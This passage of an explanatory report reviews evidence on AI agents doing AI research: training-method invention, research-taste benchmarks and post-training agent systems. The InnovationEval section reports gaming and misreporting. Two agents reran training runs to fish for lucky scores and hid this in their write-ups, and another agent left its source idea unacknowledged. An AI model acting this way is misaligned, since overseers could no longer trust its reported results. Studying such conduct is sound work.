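Yet a failed program usually produces an error message that helps explain what went wrong. SDPO uses this feedback by making the model its own teacher. After the model has written an answer, the software shows it the problem and the feedback, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each piece of that answer. A drop in likelihood in effect marks a mistake. Training then shifts the model towards the revised likelihoods, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

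In an example from the paper, the model has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which in Python includes *n*, but the feedback is to leave *n* out, so the "+ 1" is now a mistake. Suppose the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.90 before the feedback and gives it 0.09 afterwards, while the probabilities of the other pieces stay the same. The training signal for each piece is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For "+ 1" it is ln(0.09 / 0.90), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to write it. For everything else it is ln(1), which is 0, so training leaves those pieces alone.

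When the only feedback is a pass or a fail, SDPO shows the model one of its own successful attempts at the same problem. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on competitive programming. The model scored 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for an improved version of the usual method. SDPO matched the usual method's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

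Researchers already knew that models can often find their mistakes when they see an error message, and that one model can learn from another's probabilities. The insight was to combine the two by having a model with feedback teach the same model without it.

Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to running one training chip for 3,000 hours. This was 300 times the allowance in PostTrainBench. The agents had no internet access and had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one.

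Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

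The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups explained the new mechanisms at length, although these had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the mechanisms came from.

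Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a laboratory would have to check every result from such an agent. In a research loop, the damage would spread because the next agent would start from a false lesson.

Newer models came out before the project ended, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Owen and Bye could test whether an agent that had already been exposed to the idea could implement it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments with negative results. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result.

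So a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Other people had already made the method work, so Fable 5.1's negative results probably came from a mistake in the code or poor settings. Fable 5.1 had to decide whether to believe its experiments or the idea, and it wrongly believed the experiments. People usually credit this kind of judgement to experience.

InnovationEval's biggest weakness is its comparison with humans. Owen and Bye chose SDPO after it had succeeded, but many teams look for better training methods and never find one. Nobody knows how many experienced researchers would have matched SDPO with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of the paper. If only one team in ten would have, it is not surprising that two agents failed. The test also covers only one invention so far, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

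### What separates the successes from the failures

All five tests had a numerical score, so a score is not enough for agents to succeed. The amount of easy improvement left mattered more. The starting code in the speed test was very inefficient, and the best earlier method in the weak-to-strong project recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The small models in Chen and colleagues' experiment still had plenty of bad behaviour to remove, and the companies in PostTrainBench had not concentrated on function calling. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the agents started from a method that many researchers had already refined.

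This affects how well trial and error works. A change that closes half of a large gap shows up clearly in a single short run, so an agent can try 150 changes and build on the best. When the remaining improvements are about as small as the noise, each idea needs several runs. An agent then has to choose which few ideas to test, and work out whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a bug. In InnovationEval, the agents did this badly and used compute to rerun what they already had.

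The tests with the best results also had short experiments. Each experiment took half an hour in Chen and colleagues' study and less than two hours in the weak-to-strong project. When experiments are short, agents can run many of them, which makes up for poor choices about what to try, as long as somebody checks the best result on new runs and on data that the agents have not seen.

Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to give agents the InnovationEval task with a much weaker starting method. If they then made large and genuine gains, the obstacle in the original task would be the small size of the remaining improvements, and more compute for repeated runs might help. The other is to give experienced researchers the original task, with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO. If most of them also failed, the agents' 15 per cent would look much better.

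## Whether AI can tell which ideas are worth testing

An agent that can run 150 short experiments can do well even if most of its ideas are bad, but a laboratory with resources for only five large ones has to choose the right five. Several groups have therefore tested how well AI chooses ideas, separately from how well it carries them out. Nearly all of them call this research taste, but their tests measure at least three different skills.

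Suppose the team in the mathematics case has ten proposals for its next experiment and can run only one. One member is good at predicting which would raise the score most. Another can reliably tell which the most respected researchers would pick. A third comes up with an eleventh proposal, which other laboratories take up within a year. A person can have any of these skills without the others, because respected researchers sometimes agree on an idea that fails, and an idea that works may interest nobody.

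### Predicting which idea will win

Papers on new AI methods usually report how those methods performed against older ones, so the published literature contains thousands of comparisons between ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used these comparisons to build a test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. A model reads descriptions of two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predicts which did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

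The fine-tuned system chose the winner in 77 per cent of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51 per cent, and other leading models of the time did little better.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 harder pairs about language models, with five researchers to each topic.

| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 22 |
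| Best expert on each topic | 27 |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance, even in their own research areas. But the sample is small, and the system beat the best experts by only two pairs. Those experts' scores are also inflated, because Wen and colleagues selected them by their results on the same 45 pairs. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. The system scored 64 per cent on these pairs, well below its 77 per cent on the full test, for which there is no human result.

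A system could do well on such a test without understanding the ideas, perhaps by always choosing the newer one, because authors tend to publish methods that beat older ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it either. On 35 unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have read, it was right 63.6 per cent of the time.

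A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reported similar accuracy with a much smaller model. Its dataset contained 11,488 pairs of ideas from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by benchmark score. The fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, chose the winner in 77.1 per cent of the test pairs. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, chose it in 61.1 per cent.

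Two methods on a leaderboard may differ in model size or amount of data as well as in the idea. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing only ideas from the same paper. The main test ideas in Mule and colleagues' study also date from the same years as the training ideas, so the model may partly have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. However, they report that its skill carried over to leaderboards from other fields, with papers from 2024 onwards.

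Both tests leave out ideas that failed and never appeared in print. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) avoided this by having AI propose experiments and then attempting all of them. Six models each read seven recent papers about language models, working once as a single agent and once as a team. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold that each result had to pass, estimated the chance that it would pass, and ranked the five. A separate agent then attempted all five.

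Kanke graded the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five plans, so reading the code, searching the literature and designing the experiments did not measurably improve the agents' predictions.

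The agents' rankings were less impressive. Three AI auditors judged which of the five experiments had turned out most valuable, and the agent's first choice matched theirs in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. The experiment the agent had written down first matched the auditors' choice about as often. There was no human baseline, and two of the auditors were also among the models under test.

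The agents also tended to favour safe experiments. Their first choices passed 47 per cent of the time and their last choices 29 per cent. However, passing depended partly on how strict a threshold the agent had set. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. One experiment still failed because its agent had required a difference of 8 points, while the others had required 5.

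The experiment most likely to succeed may not be the best one to run. Suppose one change to a training recipe has an 80 per cent chance of adding half a point to the score and otherwise does nothing, while another has a 20 per cent chance of adding five points. The safe change would score higher in 64 of 100 comparisons and the risky one in 20, but the risky change adds 1 point on average and the safe one only 0.4. An AI that always identified the likelier winner would therefore pick the safe change, even though the risky one offers more progress per experiment.

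### Agreeing with experts

In some research, no benchmark can show which idea is better. For example, nobody can yet check a forecast of how future AI systems might deceive their developers, so the judgement of experienced researchers is the closest thing to a right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict that judgement for proposals in AI safety.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that the researchers called strongly confident. The final test uses 92 pairs in which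 a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

On those pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. They often had to compare scores from different people, because no single person outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other 18 models were close to chance.

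Luck could explain much of Fable 5's result. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score at least ten points above or below 50 per cent about one time in twenty, and the highest score among 19 such models would be close to 60 per cent on average. However, two results suggest some real skill. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly and 60 per cent when it reasoned at length. It also scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

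That implies it got only about four of the remaining 18 pairs right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs. This looks like an excessive habit of following the prompt, which better training might fix.

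Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance here, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents. The test used so few pairs that a model with some real skill could still get such a score. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement with experienced researchers simply improves along with a model's other abilities.

A more serious objection is that neither the people nor the models had long to think. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand words of reasoning. Someone deciding how to spend four months of work would read related papers and perhaps run a pilot. So the figures of 77 per cent for the researchers and 60 per cent for a model working alone both reflect first impressions, though the researchers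 had discussed theirs.

More time would settle only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed about a third of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. They attributed another 44 per cent to different expectations about what would work, or different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. In those cases there may be no single expert opinion for a model to match.

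Experts may be wrong even when they agree. A model trained to imitate the experts' majority view in Wen and colleagues' study would have learned almost nothing about which idea in each of the 45 pairs worked better.

Experts also face the narrower question of whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis at all. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research plans from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and removed the results. They labelled each plan sound or unsound based on the reviewers' scores, leaving out doubtful cases, and had 12 models judge the plans. On average, the models approved 92 per cent of the sound plans but also 74 per cent of the unsound ones, which Ho and colleagues call optimism bias.

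They then told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. The table shows what would happen to 100 plans, half of them sound, at the average rates.

| Instruction | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Unsound share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 45% |
| Strict | 18 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 36% |

A laboratory that screened plans with the strict instruction would reject nearly two-thirds of its good ones, and more than a third of the experiments it ran would still be badly designed. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 did fairly well with the strict instruction, approving 66 per cent of sound plans and 28 per cent of unsound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected every plan.

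The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so some may have marked a study down for problems that nobody could have seen in the plan. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65 per cent of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. All 12 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may judge plans better.

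### Proposing what a field goes on to do

In *IDEATASTE*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI's proposals with what researchers did next. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, including code generation, and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then looked for similar papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

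To compare citations, they divided the number of sources that a proposal and a paper shared by the total number of different sources the two cited. If each cites 20 sources and ten are the same, the overlap is 10 out of 30, or 33 per cent. To compare ideas, they had an AI judge check whether a proposal and a paper agreed on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Agreement on the parts that papers rarely share counted for more.

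Human papers seldom match each other closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human baseline. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that baseline on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. In machine-learning systems, for example, the human baseline for ideas was 13.6 per cent, so agents at 18 per cent of it would match about 2.4 per cent.

The agents found the right problem more often than they found the approach that people took to it. For example, mixture-of-experts models lose time when they have to fetch parts of the network that are not already in memory. In one paper, human researchers trained the model to reuse parts it had used recently. One agent proposed much the same training, while another proposed predicting which parts the model would need and fetching them early. The second idea may also have been good, since its low match score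 shows only that it differed from the paper.

Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas. But when reviewers scored a sample of proposals without knowing the source, they rated Llama's lowest overall, at 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas, but its proposals scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Matching human ideas is therefore a poor measure of taste, at least for comparing models.

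The human level is also a demanding standard, because someone writing in August 2026 could respond to papers and models released that spring, while the agents knew only the literature up to 2025. Zhong and colleagues also used mostly small or inexpensive models, so their result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

There is some evidence that the agents were not simply ahead of their time. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers. Proposals that resembled a human paper scored 15 points lower than the papers on expected success, and proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points lower. But both groups of proposals had overall ratings about 11 points below those of the papers. The reviewers also labelled 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their scores. In addition, ratings of expected success are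 expert predictions, which Wen and colleagues found to be unreliable.

Expert ratings of ideas have misled people before. Kanke describes an earlier study in which experts rated AI's ideas as more novel than human ones, but that advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

Scoring ideas by what a field does next also rewards following fashion. If a hundred laboratories are working on one topic, an agent that proposes ideas on that topic will match many of their papers. An agent that had proposed the Transformer several years early would have scored poorly, because very few papers from the following months would have resembled it.

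Citations have a similar weakness. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months, then had models predict the order from descriptions of the ideas. The models did badly, but the paper itself calls citation speed a flawed measure. Papers also gain citations because their authors are well known, their code is convenient or their topic is popular. Every paper in the starting pool had at least 20 citations, so the test could not show whether a model can tell a good idea from a worthless one.

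Kanke's agents chose their own questions, so their proposals can be judged without reference to later papers. The AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and reviewers judged that 73 of those 194 went beyond the paper the agent had read in a way that was not obvious. But 66 per cent of the completed experiments built on that paper, 24 per cent checked one of its claims, and only 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, both alone and in teams.

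Agents working alone produced about one sound, valuable and new experiment of this kind for every $8 spent. A laboratory might pay that price for obvious follow-ups, especially since people often skip them. It would still need someone to notice when a whole line of follow-ups was not worth pursuing.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

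### Choosing the next step in a project

Once someone has chosen the problem, AI can already match experts at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* has a model design experiments and interpret the results while a separate agent writes all the code, so coding skill does not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work on eight problems and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 chip-hours to reach a score that took an expert 40.

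This is the best evidence that AI has at least one kind of research taste, but it rests on only eight problems. Some had as few as two experts, so a stronger expert might have set a much higher baseline. Each problem came with a score and allowed at most 40 hours on an H100 chip.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have kept doubling only about every 15 months. The rates can differ because progress usually slows late in a project. If the expert needed the last 20 hours to gain a few points, a model that finishes only slightly higher may pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

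Anthropic tested research choices using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

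Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the 129 comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, and it says that this is not a like-for-like comparison. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

A model's overall win rate would depend on how often researchers make bad decisions. If a fifth of their decisions are bad, then out of 100 decisions the model would win about 13 of the 20 bad ones and 16 of the 80 good ones, or 29 in all.

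| Decisions in which the researcher goes astray | Decisions in which the model's suggestion wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

Researchers would have to go astray in about two-thirds of their decisions before the model won half the time.

This calculation is rough. The 64 per cent is for Mythos Preview alone, while the 20 per cent is for the models as a group, and Mythos Preview may have done better than the others. A model also cannot win by suggesting the same good step as the researcher, so many of the other 80 per cent may have been close to ties.

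Hindsight affects both figures. The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. That made the researcher look worse in the detours and better in the strong choices, so the 64 per cent is probably too high and the 20 per cent too low. A fairer test would pick a random sample of decisions and try both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion for each.

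The model could be very useful as a second opinion even though its suggestion is better than the researcher's only 29 per cent of the time. A researcher who could always tell which suggestion was better would improve 29 decisions in every 100. But that also takes taste, and always following the model would replace many good choices with worse ones.

### Learning taste from outcomes

Work by Wen, Mule and their colleagues weakens the argument that machines cannot acquire research judgement because nobody can put it into words. Their models learned from thousands of pairs of ideas in which one had beaten the other, without anyone explaining what makes an idea good, and then did better on pairs they had never seen.

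The models predicted less accurately when they were trained to explain their answers than when they answered without explaining. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct predictions. Its accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when it learned only from the outcomes. Mule and colleagues' reasoning model did better, at 71 per cent, but still scored about six points below the version that gave only an answer.

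Such a predictor could still save a laboratory a lot of compute by removing weak ideas, and it might help train a model that proposes better ones. But it would not produce an insight that people or agents could record and apply to a different kind of problem.

How much a model learns from outcomes also depends on what it already knows. The same 6,000 pairs raised the accuracy of an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, only from 45 to 54 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. If so, later models might gain even more from the same pairs.

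Learning from experts' preferences seems to work less well than learning from outcomes. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' choices, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked. Learning from outcomes depends much less on the personal tastes of the people who label the data.

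But the outcomes in both studies came from published work, so somebody had already decided that the idea was worth trying and the result worth reporting. A model can't learn much from them about ideas that researchers dismissed, or about which problem to work on. Kanke's approach of running even the lowest-ranked experiments fills part of this gap. AI companies could do the same with small training runs, but they could rarely afford to do it with large ones.

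They would also have to choose what to reward. A model trained only to pick ideas that succeed would learn to prefer the safe change that adds half a point. Kanke suggests a test that could expose this preference. Agents and human researchers would get the same fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, and could change their plans after the first results. To do well, they would sometimes have to spend money on an experiment that would probably fail.

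## Whether AI learns from its own experiments

Changing plans after the first results helps only if the agent interprets those results correctly. An agent that cannot learn from its experiments has to rely on the judgement its model started with, no matter how many experiments it runs.

### From a result to a lesson

To turn a result into an insight, a researcher has to record what happened, find the cause, generalise from it and change the method. An agent can record what happened perfectly and still end up worse informed than before, as in this invented example.

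An agent is post-training a small model that scores 50 on a mathematics test. The training data contain problems with short answers. The agent replaces the short answers with full worked solutions. In the same run, it turns on packing, which joins several examples into one long training sequence so that the chip wastes less time. The score falls to 48. (Suppose each score is an average of enough runs for noise not to matter.)

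The agent notes both changes and the new score. Packing looks like a minor technical setting, so the agent blames the worked solutions for the lower score. It writes down that long examples hurt this model and goes back to short answers. It leaves packing on because training now takes a third less time.

The packing software cuts off whatever does not fit at the end of a sequence. This rarely affects short answers, but worked solutions often lose their last lines, including the answer.

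| Training data | Without packing | With packing |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 | 50 |
| Worked solutions | 56 | 48 |

The agent has seen only two scores, 50 from short answers without packing and 48 from worked solutions with packing. One more run, with worked solutions but no packing, would have scored 56 and prevented the mistake. Testing packing with the short answers would have made the agent even surer that the solutions were to blame, because packing would have looked harmless. When two changes may affect each other, testing each one separately is the safe course.

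The false lesson then leads the agent to make worse choices. Suppose it next wants to teach the model programming, using either short snippets or programs with long explanations. Because of its note, it chooses the snippets. If it tried the explanations, packing would cut those off too, and the poor score would seem to confirm the note. Had the agent learned instead that this packing setting damages long examples, it could have improved the mathematics score and known to check for the problem in every later dataset.

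### Where an agent can keep a lesson

A language model does not retain the results of an experimental run unless something stores them. The simplest place to store them is the working context, the text the model can process at once, which includes its instructions, recent work and the output of its programs.

| Place | How long the lesson lasts | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Until the session ends | Early results, as later logs crowd them out |
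| Notes | As long as the files exist | Anything it did not write down or does not reread |
| Searchable library | Across projects | Details missing from the summary, and entries the search fails to find |
| The model's weights | Until later training changes them | The source of the lesson, so nobody can easily check or delete it |

In the packing example, the lesson "long examples hurt this model" leaves out the important detail that packing was on. The full log would show this, but an agent that searched a library of one-line lessons would not see it.

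The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* orders methods of self-improvement by how long their effects last. A revised answer affects only the current task, while changes to an agent's harness or skill library can accumulate indefinitely. The survey also mentions "scientific amnesia", in which a system behaves better from one campaign to the next but accumulates no knowledge of how to do research.

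Four post-training systems from 2026, AutoTrainess, TrainExplorer, ImproveAnyTask and Athanor, try to help agents learn from experiments. All four train small models without changing the weights of the agent's own model, so any lesson has to be stored as text, data or code.

### What a log is worth

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents several tools based on how human engineers work, including the log and fixed procedures for preparing data, training and evaluation. After each training run, the agent reads 15 randomly chosen test answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the way the test runs the model. It then logs the data, the settings and the result, along with its reasons for the run, its analysis and the next step. Before the next run, it has to name one objective and say what would count as success.

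On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 26.9 with these tools and 23.2 without them. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 12.1 to 19.6. Yu and colleagues then removed one tool at a time on a single base model. Removing the log and the planning rules together lowered the score by 8.5 points.

| Setup | Score | Trained models the agent went on to test | Improvements it kept | Success rate |
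|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 26.7 | 86 | 5 | 5.8% |
| All tools | 32.6 | 111 | 7 | 6.3% |
| All tools except log and planning | 24.1 | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |

With the log and the planning rules, the agent ran far more experiments, but each was about as likely to lead to an improvement as it was without them. The main benefit seems to have been practical. Without the log, the agent lost track of which model to test and which server was running, and the share of its evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6 to 19.6 per cent.

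There were too few improvements to rule out a real difference in the quality of the experiments. The agent without the log also scored below the plain agent, which had no log either, so the other tools may depend on the log, or scores may vary a lot between runs. Still, the 8.5-point loss is weak evidence that the agent was learning lessons, because without the log it would also waste time looking for files.

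### One change at a time

*TrainExplorer* is more directly about finding causes. The example above of an agent that adds worked solutions and turns on packing in one experiment comes from the paper, but the scores are invented. In the paper's system, one agent proposes changing a single component of an earlier training recipe, a second builds and runs the changed recipe, and a third compares the new model's scores and individual answers with the earlier model's. The third agent then saves a lesson in a memory bank, with links to the logs, test answers and settings behind it.

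On PostTrainBench, this system beat Claude Code with the same underlying model, but it did worse when it could change several components at once. It still had its full history and feedback in that setting, so the agent learned less from records of experiments that mixed several changes than from records of experiments that isolated one. No test removed the memory bank, so the memory bank's contribution is unknown.

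Changing one thing at a time does not always reveal the cause. If packing had already been on in the example, switching only the data would have lowered the score from 50 to 48 and made the worked solutions look like the cause again. To find the real cause, the agent would have had to look at the training data or the model's answers and notice that the endings were missing.

### Testing several explanations of a failure

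When each training run takes hours, a wrong diagnosis wastes a lot of time. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that noticed that 4 per cent of a model's answers stopped at the length limit. The agent trained the model to write shorter answers, and accuracy fell.

The harness makes the agent test uncertain causes of failure before it trains anything. If the length limit might be the cause, the harness raises the limit and reruns the failed questions. If the model might be able to answer a question, but not reliably, the harness draws several more answers and checks whether any is correct. The agent then works on the cause for which the tests recovered the most marks.

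| Suspected cause | Failures it might explain | Test | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length limit cuts answers off | 50 | Raise the limit | 5 |
| The prompt leads to the wrong answer format | 15 | Change the prompt | 12 |
| The model solves such problems only sometimes | 35 | Draw ten more answers | 21 |

An agent that went by the most common symptom would work on the length limit and could recover only five questions. The tests point instead to the problems that the model can solve but often doesn't. Yao and colleagues warn that recovering an answer does not prove that the agent has found the only cause, or that training will help. Drawing more answers can be especially misleading on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random among four options ten times has a 94 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once.

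The agent then looks for a training strategy that would fix the problem. Training on any example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the harness can calculate that direction in minutes without completing a training run. It compares each strategy's direction with the one that would correct the failed answers, and with those that would preserve the model's existing skills. The score is

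cos(strategy, correction) + β × (worst conflict with an existing skill),

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, the conflict is zero or negative, and β sets how much conflicts count. With β = 1, a strategy that matches the correction at 0.5 but conflicts with an existing skill at −0.4 scores 0.1. It loses to a strategy that matches at only 0.3 but has no conflict.

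Yao and colleagues tested the harness on 13 tasks. Each task was limited to 24 hours, the equivalent of eight Nvidia H20 chips and three rounds of training. The harness raised a base model's score by 17.5 points on average, compared with 6.8 for Claude Code using the same underlying model. On a post-trained version of the base model, the gains were 11.3 and 3.5 points.

Yao and colleagues also replaced parts of the harness with the agent's own judgement on six tasks. The average score fell by 7.1 points without the structured diagnosis, by 5.1 without the structured choice of strategy, and by 9.2 without the small trial runs that catch faults before full training. These averages come from only two runs per task. The harness also stores successful strategies and scripts, and records every failed attempt. These records inform the choice of strategy, so they may account for some of the 5.1-point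 drop, but Yao and colleagues did not test them separately.

Diagnosis did not always succeed. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, three attempts in a row failed to improve the model that had already been post-trained. Yao and colleagues suspect that the training data did not match the test and that the model lost some of its existing knowledge, but their records do not establish a single cause.

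### How one agent found a cause

In Athanor's 104-hour campaign, each of the four agents had eight chips and could run several experiments at once. Jobs ran in the background, and agents received each result as soon as it was ready. The agents spent only 3.6 per cent of their time reasoning and 87 per cent waiting for jobs, while the chips were running jobs 93 per cent of the time.

The system automatically recorded every request, result and code change, along with which earlier models each new model came from. When the computing platform took back three of the four machines during the campaign, the agents used this record to resume on new ones. They lost 23 chip-hours of work in progress and any files that existed only on the old machines.

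The best example of an agent learning from a result comes from this campaign. At hour 10, one agent's model scored 49.7, and many of its answers had stopped at the length limit. The agent read the cut-off answers and found that the cause differed by type of problem. In the logic puzzles, 238 of 292 cut-off answers repeated the same text until they ran out of space. In mathematics, only 46 of 486 did so, and most of the rest were too long.

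The agent first tried reinforcement learning, but the loops remained. The agent worked out that the model looped when it always chose the likeliest next piece of text, as it did in five of the six tests. In training, the model chose partly at random and rarely looped, so there was little to correct. The agent therefore had the model always choose the likeliest text for a quarter of the training answers. Looping answers then appeared in training and scored zero, which discouraged them. Loops in a small set of test answers fell from 86 to 18, and the model's overall score rose to 57.3.

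The agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems, so the score alone could not show which change had helped. However, loops did become less common, as they should if the agent's explanation was right. A second agent then added the same fix to a different model, whose score rose from 52.2 to 56.5 after a little more training. All four agents were using the fix within six hours of its first use. This is an insight on a small scale, because the agents found a cause, wrote down a general lesson and changed what they did next.

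The agents found the lesson on their own, but people helped to spread it. For almost 16 hours, the agents read each other's files but wrote nothing for each other. The operator then told them that the final result would be the team's best model, a fact left out of their instructions. Within minutes, they began leaving notes for each other.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare their agents with plain agents or test them without the record. The unmodified starter code scored 36.4 on the tests during the campaign, and the team's final model scored 66.1. This difference measures the value of the whole campaign, so it could be large even if the stored lessons contributed little.

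### Lessons for the next project

The agents in Athanor also wrote general rules for their teammates. One was that averaging two equally strong models with different training histories adds about 2.7 points. This is more useful than a note that one particular average worked, because teammates can use it to predict when averaging will help and by how much. But the rule is based on a few results from one campaign with one base model, and nobody has tested it elsewhere.

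None of the four projects measured how much the lessons from one campaign help an agent with the next. Much of the stored knowledge in these systems came from people. TrainExplorer's strategies come from published papers, and AutoTrainess's procedures are based on human experience. Both systems did worse without this knowledge, which shows that agents can use general lessons, but not that they can produce lessons worth keeping.

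A fair test would use three fresh agents, all working on a different model from the one in the original project. One would get the notes that an agent wrote during that project, another would get the project's raw logs, and the third would get nothing. If the notes helped no more than the raw logs, the agent that wrote the notes would have recorded its results without generalising from them. The notes could also do harm, as they would in the packing example.

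### Repairs without rethinking

An agent that finds a problem still has to act on it. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench to see what agents changed between training runs. They counted a change of strategy if the agent switched its training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages. They counted everything else, such as fixing a bug or adjusting a setting, as execution.

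Agents were good at execution. They repaired failed runs and improved the base models on every test. But they changed strategy in only 74 (2.1 per cent) of the 3,557 steps from one run to the next.

Sticking to a strategy could be sensible, since an agent has only ten hours and a new approach may take several hours to set up. There are no figures on how often human researchers would switch under the same conditions. However, the agents' first choices seem to have had little to do with the task. Claude Code usually started by training all of a model's weights on example answers, while Codex usually started by training a small set of added weights. This difference appeared for every combination of base model and test.

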